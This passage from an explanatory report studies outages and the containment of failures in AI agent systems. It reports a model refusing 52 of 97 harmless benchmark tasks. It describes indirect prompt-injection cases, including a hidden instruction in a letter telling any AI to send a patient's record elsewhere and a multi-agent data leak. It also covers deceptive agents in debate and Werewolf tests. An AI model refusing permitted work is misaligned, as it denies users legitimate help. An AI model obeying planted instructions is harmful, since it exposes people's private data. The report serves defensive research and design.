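|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty file of detection rules | 78 minutes | It took ten days for about 99% of its programs on Windows computers to be back online |
| AWS, October 2025 | Empty address record for a database service | Just over 2½ hours | Customers had trouble starting new servers for more than 11 hours |
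| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Oversized input file for a machine-learning model | About 3 hours | Some services took another 2½ hours to recover |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Emergency switch-off of test rules | 25 minutes | Traffic returned to normal |

CrowdStrike's faulty file contained a rule that used 21 values, while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never had to read it. The new rule required a particular 21st value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A checking program had approved the rule because it also expected 21 values, and so, like the hospital's checking agent, relied on the same wrong information as the thing it checked.

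TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows devices. The update still disrupted hospitals and airlines. Many computers kept restarting, and withdrawing the file did not repair them. Rollback protects machines that have not yet received a change, but it may do little for those the change has already disabled.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company was already releasing new versions of its software in stages before the incident, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new attacks. An update to these rules crashed 8.5 million computers. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to a random 1% of those computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike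 has since introduced stages for the rules, with an observation period after each, and given customers more control over when they receive new rules.

Cloudflare's November outage began with a change to database permissions. A machine-learning model at Cloudflare estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot, and the database generates a new input file for it every few minutes. The permissions change put duplicate entries in the file, which pushed it over a limit of 200 features (Cloudflare, 2025). The file spread across the whole network and caused software that carried customers' traffic to fail.

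Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, and staff suspected an attack. Staging one component gives limited protection if its output goes everywhere at once. Debugging tools consumed a lot of processing power during the outage. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the page where customers manage their settings.

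In December 2025, Cloudflare staff were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used web programming tool. The change itself did no harm, but a test tool could not handle it, so staff turned the tool off with an emergency cut-off switch that reached every server within seconds. They had never used the switch on the type of rule that ran the tool, and doing so triggered an old bug. The resulting outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

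Only Cloudflare's older traffic software had the December bug. In November both the old and the new software had failed, but in different ways. Running two versions limited the damage in December, but it also means more code to maintain and test.

The AWS outage began with an interaction between redundant copies of a program, not with a new release. Three independent copies updated the address records for DynamoDB, a database service, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one, because it had checked that its set was the newest only before it started. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, leaving the service with no addresses.

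Restoring the addresses exposed a second problem, in the program that manages AWS's physical servers. The program had to re-establish contact with a very large number of servers, and each attempt took so long that it timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines to clear their queues, and the program recovered about three hours after the addresses returned.

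Later that morning, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks wrongly classed healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, leaving some applications short of capacity. Connection errors stopped after engineers disabled the automatic removal. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity such checks can remove, and plans to restrict incoming work in one affected system based on its queue length. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or worked poorly, and criticises AWS's summary for not explaining why recovery took so long.

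### Cloudflare's programme to limit failures

After its two outages, Cloudflare prioritised a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company had released software in stages but sent settings changes to its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that this speed helps against attackers but is rarely necessary.

Cloudflare declared the programme complete in May 2026. The company's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a system that releases most internal settings changes in stages, measures their effects and reverses them automatically if the measurements worsen. If software cannot read a new file, it uses the last one that worked. If there is none, engineers have decided for each product whether to let traffic through with reduced functions or to block it. Bot detection lets traffic through. For the hospital's dose check, it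 would be safer to block every unchecked dose and send it to a pharmacist.

Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes reach non-paying customers first, so those customers bear more of the risk. For one such service, the release process ran more than 50 times in a week, which shows that staged changes can still be frequent. During the outages, security controls and failures in Cloudflare's own products kept staff from using tools they needed for repairs. The company has since created backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 people.

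Cloudflare claims that the completed work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible because the work addressed their known causes, but a stronger test would be how often and how widely the network fails over the next few years.

AI agents also review changes to Cloudflare's code, and when they find a possible breach of the company's engineering rules, people must do an additional review. Changes written by AI agents could go through the same staged release, because the measurements do not depend on who wrote the change. But if agents produced changes faster than staff could observe the effects, there would be pressure to shorten the observation period.

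A short observation period can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the hospital tries a new dosing model on a ward that dispenses 200 doses a day, and the model makes a dangerous error in one dose in 1,000. The chance that at least one such error has occurred is about 18% after one day and reaches 95% only after 15 days, and somebody must still notice the error. If the new model also corrects a fault in the old one, patients on the other wards remain exposed to that fault during the trial.

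Measurements can also stop a good release by mistake. Cloudflare lets teams set a low tolerance for errors, even if this causes false alarms. For a security update, each false alarm leaves customers unprotected for longer, so the right tolerance depends on how soon attackers are likely to exploit the flaw and how much damage a bad update could do.

### Why wrong answers do not open the breaker

The standard circuit breaker counts technical failures such as error messages and requests that time out. If the dosing agent wrongly proposes the usual dose for a patient with failing kidneys, the breaker counts a success because the answer arrives on time and in the correct format. In the half-open state, several such answers in a row would close the breaker and restore normal operation.

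Conventional software can fail in the same way. During Cloudflare's November outage, the older traffic software produced no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors. AWS designed its customer support centre to bypass an account system if requests to that system failed. The account system returned invalid answers instead, so the bypass did not start and legitimate customers could not use the centre.

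A breaker for AI errors has to use evidence about the answers themselves. The easiest evidence to collect is often their overall pattern. A score of zero for every request would stand out, as would a sudden fall in the share of patients for whom the dosing agent recommends a reduced dose. But such a change may be harmless, just as a surge in transactions between agents may be, and a single wrong dose would barely change the overall pattern.

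Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, suggest checking a model's uncertainty before another part of the system relies on its output. A very uncertain answer would go to a person or trigger a fallback. They present this as a direction for research and report no experiments. The check would probably not catch the missing kidney result, because the dosing agent could have low uncertainty about the usual dose if nothing in the summary suggested a problem. They also warn that redundant models and frequent checks use more computing power and energy, and propose using fewer of both when the risk is low.

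The hospital could also send invented patients with known correct doses through the chain, with the dispensing cabinet disconnected. A run of wrong doses would open the breaker, which would close again only after the trial requests in the half-open state produced correct doses. This tests the summary and the dose together, but only for the kinds of patient that staff thought to include. For real patients, the breaker could count the proposed doses that conflict with the laboratory's own results. It could then open within minutes, whereas harm to patients might take days to appear in their records.

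## Experiments on limiting what an AI system can reach

A circuit breaker responds after something measurable has gone wrong. Designers can also limit beforehand what an AI system can reach, so that a wrong or hostile output does little harm. In software, researchers have tested such limits mainly against deliberate attacks. Builders of aircraft, vehicles and robots use another kind of separation, in which a simple program takes over from a complicated one while there is still time to stay within safe limits.

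### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a web page, e-mail or document that reads like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The injection is direct if the user types the instruction, and indirect if someone else plants it in material that the model reads during a task.

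Suppose an agent in the hospital handles letters from outside clinics. A nurse asks it to send a patient's discharge summary to the family doctor, whose address is in the latest letter. Somebody has added an instruction to that letter, in white type, for any AI system to send the patient's whole record to another address. If the same agent reads the letter and sends the e-mail, only the model's judgement can stop it from following that instruction.

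Developers can train models to ignore orders embedded in untrusted text, filter incoming text or mark it as untrusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that these defences generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful effects.

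### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code line by line. The planning model sees the nurse's request and a description of the available tools, but not the letter. It writes the whole plan as a short program:

```
letter  = latest_letter(patient)
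address = reader("Find the family doctor's e-mail address", letter)
summary = discharge_summary(patient)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

The interpreter then carries out the plan in four steps:

1. It fetches the letter and stores it under a name. The planning model never sees the contents.
2. It passes the letter to the second model, the reader, which returns an address. The reader has no tools, so it cannot send anything even if it obeys the planted line.
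3. It labels each value with its origin and with who may see it. The address comes from an outside letter, and the summary is private. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. A rule might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an outside document unless the address is also in the hospital's directory.

The planted line cannot add a second e-mail, because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the letter. It can still cause the reader to return the attacker's address, in which case only the policy check protects the record.

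*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) sets out this limit formally. Under a fixed plan, an injection cannot add a tool call, but it can cause a wrong answer that the plan then uses. Suppose a letter falsely states that a patient's kidneys are healthy. The reader reports "normal", the plan proposes the usual dose, and every action stays within the plan. CaMeL would also do nothing about the summary with the missing kidney result, which involved no attacker.

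### Per-task permissions and design patterns

A simpler restriction is to give an agent only the tools that its current task requires. Before reading any outside data, the model chooses the tools it will need, and the software around it disables the rest. An agent that is looking up a test result then cannot send e-mail, whatever the result contains. This does not help when the task and the attack need the same tool. The nurse's request requires e-mail, so the agent can still send it while reading the letter.

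Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, several of which go further:

| Pattern | Restriction | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | It cannot use the results in later steps |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | An injection can change the text of a planned e-mail |
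| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can get itself misclassified |
| Dual model | The planner handles the reader's answers as named variables without seeing them | A variable can hold a false value |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The program can use a false value |
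| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The request can still shape the first database query |

The last pattern deals with hostile users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to a chatbot that answers questions about medication leaflets. They also apply map-reduce to an agent that collects invoices and e-mails them to the accounts department. A model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve with a fake invoice, but it cannot make the agent send other files.

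Each pattern gives up generality. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark that most of these studies use. It gives agents 97 realistic tasks, such as managing e-mail, bank payments and travel bookings, and plants injections in the data they read. The first version had 629 security test cases, and later studies used 949.

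Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences for agents running on the model GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Per-task tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
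| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

The CaMeL row is the least certain. The team could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published figures, and the 53.6% has a margin of about ten points either way. In a critique, Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67% without naming the model. CaMeL also needs more computing. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it typically used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. (Tokens are the word fragments that models process.)

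Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If one task in ten contains an attack, the table implies that CaMeL loses between four and five completed tasks for each attack it prevents. If one in 1,000 does, it loses about 500. A company might accept that loss for an agent that can release drugs or make large payments, but not for an assistant that sorts newsletters.

The sanitizer is a language model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool's output before the agent reads it. Like CaMeL, it let no attacks succeed, and the agent completed many more tasks with it than with CaMeL. This is weaker evidence against separation than it looks. According to the sanitizer's developers, weak attacks, faulty success measures and programming errors in the existing benchmarks make defences look better than they are. On another benchmark, 16.3% of attacks succeeded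 despite the sanitizer, although some of these were harmless actions that the benchmark counted as attacks. A cleverer injection might also fool the sanitizer, because it has to read the hostile text, which CaMeL's planner never sees.

### Tests with newer attacks and models

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows how quickly a fixed benchmark goes out of date. None of the original attacks it selected succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate but completed only 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, as they would be with 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single attack.

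*AutoDojo* (2026) also generated new attacks and ran them against CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on five models. Attack success rates mostly stayed below 5%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed varied widely between models. A single figure for CaMeL's effect on task completion can mislead, because that effect depends heavily on how well the planning model writes code.

The multi-agent test by Peters-Gill and colleagues shows this more clearly. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and added one that delegates work to them. The table compares undefended agents with a system in which every agent runs CaMeL:

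| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because it associated the test environment with attacks.

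CaMeL reduced task success much less for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two newer models also had less to gain from it on this benchmark. GPT-5.5's task success fell by 13 points with no measured benefit. The defence could still be useful for strong models, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt had some success against every frontier model. Even zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, and at that rate an attacker who tried thousands of times would expect to succeed more than once.

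CaMeL reduced task success on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks such as finding the sensors that would reveal an overheating compressor. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

These tests are not fully independent of CaMeL, because Ilia Shumailov, one of its designers, co-wrote the multi-agent study and the computer-use study described below.

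### Separate defences that fail together

A few attacks still succeeded when every agent ran CaMeL, and all of them used the same gap. In a demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database agent and the coordinating agent treated the data as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, and its planner added an e-mail that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

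Each agent worked as designed, but the system as a whole leaked the data, which illustrates Leveson's distinction between reliable parts and a safe system. The researchers also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents with one untrusted data source will have some request that makes it vulnerable in this way.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels, one for instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and one for data, which the receiving planner can refer to by name but cannot read. No attacks succeeded against it. For the two strongest models in the maintenance benchmark, it reduced task success little more than ordinary CaMeL did, but GPT-4.1's success on the divided AgentDojo tasks fell further, from 38.1% to 24.7%.

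### Limits on delegation, numbers and shared context

Anthropic's Managed Agents framework limits how many levels of delegation agents can create and how many agents can run at once in a session. It also keeps each helper agent's context (the text its model can see) separate. Tencent Cloud gives each agent its own operating system kernel, so that a failure in one agent does not spread to others on the same machine.

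A depth limit matters because each level of delegation multiplies the number of agents. If every agent may start five helpers, three levels of delegation can produce 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents, while one level can produce only six. A cap of 20 agents running at once would control the load on a shared database but not the total over a day, since new agents can start as others finish. Both limits can also hinder legitimate work, because a large task may need more helpers than the cap allows, and an agent that cannot delegate has to keep everything in one long context.

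Separate contexts protect against old injections as well as current ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that if a helper keeps its conversation history between jobs, earlier outputs may contain untrusted text. A fresh helper avoids this but has to rebuild the information the old one had. Separate contexts also work only if agents have no other place to leave text for one another. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had such a place in July 2026.

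### Tasks that separation makes impossible

A planner that cannot see the data cannot plan a task whose steps depend on the data. If a doctor tells the hospital's agent to read a specialist's letter and do whatever it recommends, the planner cannot choose the actions because CaMeL hides the letter's text from it. Fault-finding is difficult for the same reason, since each result determines what to examine next. In the multi-agent tests, most failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data.

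Designers can recover some of these tasks by anticipating the possibilities. The hospital's plan could include branches for repeating a test, booking an appointment and changing a dose, and send any other recommendation to a doctor. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes one large program in advance, with branches for events such as an unexpected cookie notice. The average plan made 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and roughly half of its steps were alternatives that a given run never used.

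This worked only partly. On 109 tasks that an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the separated version solved 28.4% in one attempt and 56.9% if any of five attempts counted. The paper bases its claim to keep up to 57% of performance on the second figure, but this applies only if somebody can identify the successful attempt. For an irreversible action such as dispensing a drug, four failures beforehand would be unacceptable. The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and a variant that consulted the planner again after each step used 29.6 times as many.

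Separation can also hide accidental errors. In several maintenance tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The coordinating agent had written its program before the answer arrived, so it continued without detecting the substitution. In the hospital, the plan might use last month's kidney result as today's. Blocking the link that an attacker could use also limits what the planner can see, so the decoupling adds some opacity. The interpreter could check the date on every result, but only if someone had required that check.

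### How a badly written policy defeats the defence

CaMeL's labels have no effect unless a policy uses them. Peters-Gill et al. and Foerster et al. ran their tests without any policies, so their results show how well a fixed plan resists takeover, not how well the complete system protects data. Configuring policies would have required arbitrary choices that affected the results, but a hospital using the system has to make those choices.

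Suppose the hospital's rule allows staff to send a summary to any address in the patient's file. The file holds the addresses of the patient's doctors, but the hospital also stores incoming letters there, so a letter from the attacker adds the attacker's address to the allowed ones. The interpreter then applies the rule correctly and still allows the summary to go to the attacker.

A policy can also miss information that passes through a choice instead of a value. For example, the reader might check private notes for an infection, and the plan might then send an outside clinic one of two standard messages depending on the answer. Neither message contains anything from the notes, so both can carry harmless labels, yet the clinic can tell from the message it receives whether the notes indicate an infection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels that follow data but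 not branches are insufficient for some plans. CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these dependencies, and multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw. Tallam and Miller add that the number of requests, the errors and the time a program takes can reveal private information.

A useful policy is hard to write for an agent that clicks on a screen. A rule can restrict who receives an e-mail, but a click at a given position might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. To distinguish these, the interpreter would need a description of the screen from the model that reads untrusted images. False information on the screen can therefore still steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan.

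When rules are too strict, staff who cannot get their work done look for ways around them. Tallam and Miller propose light checks for reading open data, a confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and full checks for actions that are irreversible or visible outside. They expect this to raise task completion, but the support they cite comes from other kinds of access control, not from CaMeL. They also warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Both work for SentinelAI, a security company, and they base some of their estimates on internal tests.

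### Runtime assurance in physical systems

Designers of a physical system can sometimes calculate which states are dangerous, and runtime assurance relies on this. A learned controller steers the machine, a simple monitor predicts where the machine could be a moment later, and a fallback controller takes over if that position might be unsafe. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the learned controller, which may be too complicated to verify.

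The monitor must switch while the fallback can still succeed. Let S be the set of safe states, and let R be the part of S from which engineers have shown that the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The monitor makes a decision every Δ seconds, and the rule is:

*Let the learned controller act only if every state it could reach within the next Δ seconds lies in R. Otherwise switch to the fallback.*

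If the machine starts in R, it stays safe, because either every possible next state is in R or the fallback takes over from the current state, which is in R. This holds however badly the learned controller behaves, provided that the sensors, the model of the machine and the fallback work as assumed.

Take an invented delivery robot in a hospital corridor, with an obstacle that does not move. The robot travels at speed v, can accelerate by at most A, and brakes at a rate b. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates fully until the next decision, and the fallback then brakes to a stop. The monitor must start braking now if the distance to the obstacle is less than

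vΔ + ½AΔ² + (v + AΔ)² / 2b

With v = 2 metres per second, Δ = 0.1 seconds, A = 1 and b = 2 metres per second squared, the threshold is about 1.3 metres. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, and would need about 2.4 metres. If the engineers had assumed a dry floor, the robot would hit the obstacle at more than 1 metre per second, even though the monitor switched when its rule required.

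Assuming a wet floor at all times avoids this but slows the robot down. If obstacles are often 1.5 metres ahead, the robot can travel at about 2.2 metres per second without triggering the brakes when the floor is assumed to be dry, but only about 1.5 when it is assumed to be wet. On dry days, the robot therefore runs nearly 30% slower than it could. A sensor that measures grip could recover some of that speed, but it would be another part that can fail.

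The US Air Force has operated a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. Just before recovery would become impossible, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots, including a trainee who lost consciousness in 2016. The designers made it wait this long so that it would not interrupt deliberate low flying. This limits the loss of performance but leaves little margin for an error in the map.

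The car in the Tempe crash had a similar system, Volvo's automatic braking, but Uber had disabled it. Volvo's simulations of the crash measured the benefit of that braking but not how often it would have interrupted normal driving. Uber's own software did the opposite of what the switching rule requires, because its one-second pause lasted until it was too late for any fallback to stop the car.

The method also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but not in front of the doors to an operating theatre, and Waymo's stopped cars blocked an ambulance. An aircraft cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying. For an agent that sends messages or changes records, there is no equation like the one for braking distance. CaMeL's policy check runs just before the action, as the robot's monitor does, but it can only apply rules written in advance, while the monitor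 calculates what will happen next. Where an agent's output leads to a physical action, engineers can use both. The policy restricts which instructions reach the robot, and the monitor brakes in time even if a harmful one gets through.

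## Experiments on errors passing between AI agents

Permission limits do little about unintentional errors, such as the data for the wrong machine in the maintenance tests. Researchers have begun to measure how far such errors spread through a team of agents and what stops them.

### How a mistake becomes trusted input

An agent usually receives another agent's message without the evidence behind it. If the hospital's summarising agent writes that a patient has no other conditions, the dosing agent cannot tell whether the notes stated this or the summary left something out. Reid and colleagues add that developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so an agent tends to accept another agent's output as legitimate. It may also fill a gap with a plausible guess instead of asking. Later agents build on the guess, and the final output may not show that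 one was made.

Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, in a scheme called MAST. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the scheme's three broad groups: poorly specified tasks, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. It also cites the scheme's agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reid and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of failures came from miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information, drifting from the task or not asking for clarification. Such counts do not show how often teams fail, or whether a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

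### Chains, hubs and open discussion

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as if it were an infection. Let s(t) list the probability that each agent holds the error after t rounds, and let the matrix A record which agents receive messages from which. In each round the error crosses a link with probability β, and an agent that holds it recovers with probability δ. While the error is still rare,

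s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

where I is the identity matrix. The error grows at first if βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, measures how strongly the links reinforce one another. The condition plays the same role as the multiplier of 1 in the earlier calculation of spread.

For five agents with two-way links, ρ(A) is about 1.7 if they form a chain, 2 if four of them communicate only through the fifth, a hub, and 4 if they all communicate with each other. If agents correct a fifth of their errors in each round, an error grows once β exceeds about 12% in the chain, 10% with the hub and 5% when all communicate with each other. If messages in the chain travel only forwards, ρ(A) is 0 and the error cannot circulate, but it can still reach the last agent and spoil the result.

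In the tests, errors quickly saturated teams with a hub or many links, but built up more slowly in decentralised teams. If β were the same in every team, the formula would predict the fastest growth where everyone hears everyone. If the decentralised teams were linked that densely, each message must have been less likely to pass the error on, perhaps because agents also heard conflicting claims. The model's curves closely follow the measured ones, but the researchers fitted its parameters to those measurements, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

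Other researchers have put a hostile agent into a team. Reid and colleagues describe debates in which one persuasive adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. An agent told to persuade probably does more damage than one that makes an honest mistake and states it once.

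Kim and colleagues studied ordinary errors by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the task and checks the results. In a decentralised team, agents debate until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents also send some messages directly to each other. The researchers tested 260 combinations of structure, model and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same.

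| Structure | Tasks completed | Average turns per task | Estimated extra work from errors (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column gives an estimate, based on the records of the runs, of how much extra computation coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes as single agents. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at about 53%, a ratio of 1.2. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the teams, the figures in the last column did not significantly predict success.

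The two studies' findings on hubs seem to conflict, since hubs spread errors quickly in *From Spark to Fire* but contained them best in Kim and colleagues' comparison. This is probably because Kim and colleagues' coordinator checks the other agents' work before combining it, whereas a hub that only relays messages gives everyone the same error. Where the error starts also matters, because a worker's mistake has to get past the coordinator, while the coordinator's own mistake reaches every worker. In the extended hospital example, the summarising agent is a hub for doses, tests and discharge letters, and no other agent checks its summary against the notes.

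The error type closest to the missing kidney result is "context omission", in which an agent fails to use information established earlier. Its rate was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised ones and 8.3% in centralised ones, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. A coordinator can notice such an omission only if it has seen the information itself.

### When a single agent does better

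The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while others study the news and the company's operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, however, each step in making an object depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work.

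The equal budgets put teams at a disadvantage, because an agent that spends its share on messages has less left for the task. A company willing to pay for more computing might get better results from a team, but the costs rise steeply with team size. Kim and colleagues' fitted formula predicts about 7 turns per task for one agent, 69 for six and 157 for ten.

They conclude that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, but not in the office tasks, where decentralised teams completed 66% and single agents 63%. The statistical model behind the threshold explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, although it picked the best structure in 87% of the cases held back for testing. The software and command-line benchmarks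 used only 20 tasks per combination, so each result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The newest models in the study date from 2025. If the threshold holds for stronger models, teams should become less useful for the same tasks, because a single agent will score above 45% on more of them.

Working out a dose is closer to the Minecraft task than to financial analysis, because the right dose depends on what the notes contain. Having one agent both read the notes and propose the dose would remove the handoff where the kidney result was lost.

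### Structured handoffs

When a handoff is necessary, a fixed form like the hospital's can expose missing information. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a flight to Sydney as plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with empty fields for departure airport and cabin class would have made the agent ask for those details before booking.

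Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested handoffs on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer while working on the problem, and a critic reviewed the result. He filled these roles with eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the simple handoff, each model passed on the question and its current answer. In the structured handoff, the system validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format.

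| Benchmark | Simple, average of eight | Structured, average of eight | Best structured combination | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 84.7% | 89.2% | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| PythonIO (programming) | 79.9% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 79.1% | 80.7% | 85.2% | 84.5% |

Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. The structure seems to have helped mainly by preventing later models from spoiling correct answers. For example, Gemini alone answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly. When Gemini planned and the two weaker models followed, accuracy fell to 71.7% in the simple version but stayed at 99.2% in the structured one.

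Compared with the best single model, the benefit almost disappears. Three copies of Gemini with structured handoffs correctly answered about three more of the 263 exam questions than one copy did, and two more of the 283 logic questions. One copy typically took 11 to 15 seconds and cost just over a cent per question. If each of three copies in sequence took about as long as a single run, the time and cost would roughly triple.

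The experiment does not isolate the effect of the message format, because the structured version also defined a role for each model, which may have led the models to reason more carefully. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 61.4% to 97.6% on the programming questions, a gain that seems too large to come from tidier messages alone.

According to Reid and colleagues' summary, a flawed plan was the best predictor of failure in Barrak's study, and later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. Barrak's method may overstate the planner's role in failures, because it attributes the error to the planner whenever all three models are wrong, even if the question was so hard that the executor would have failed on its own.

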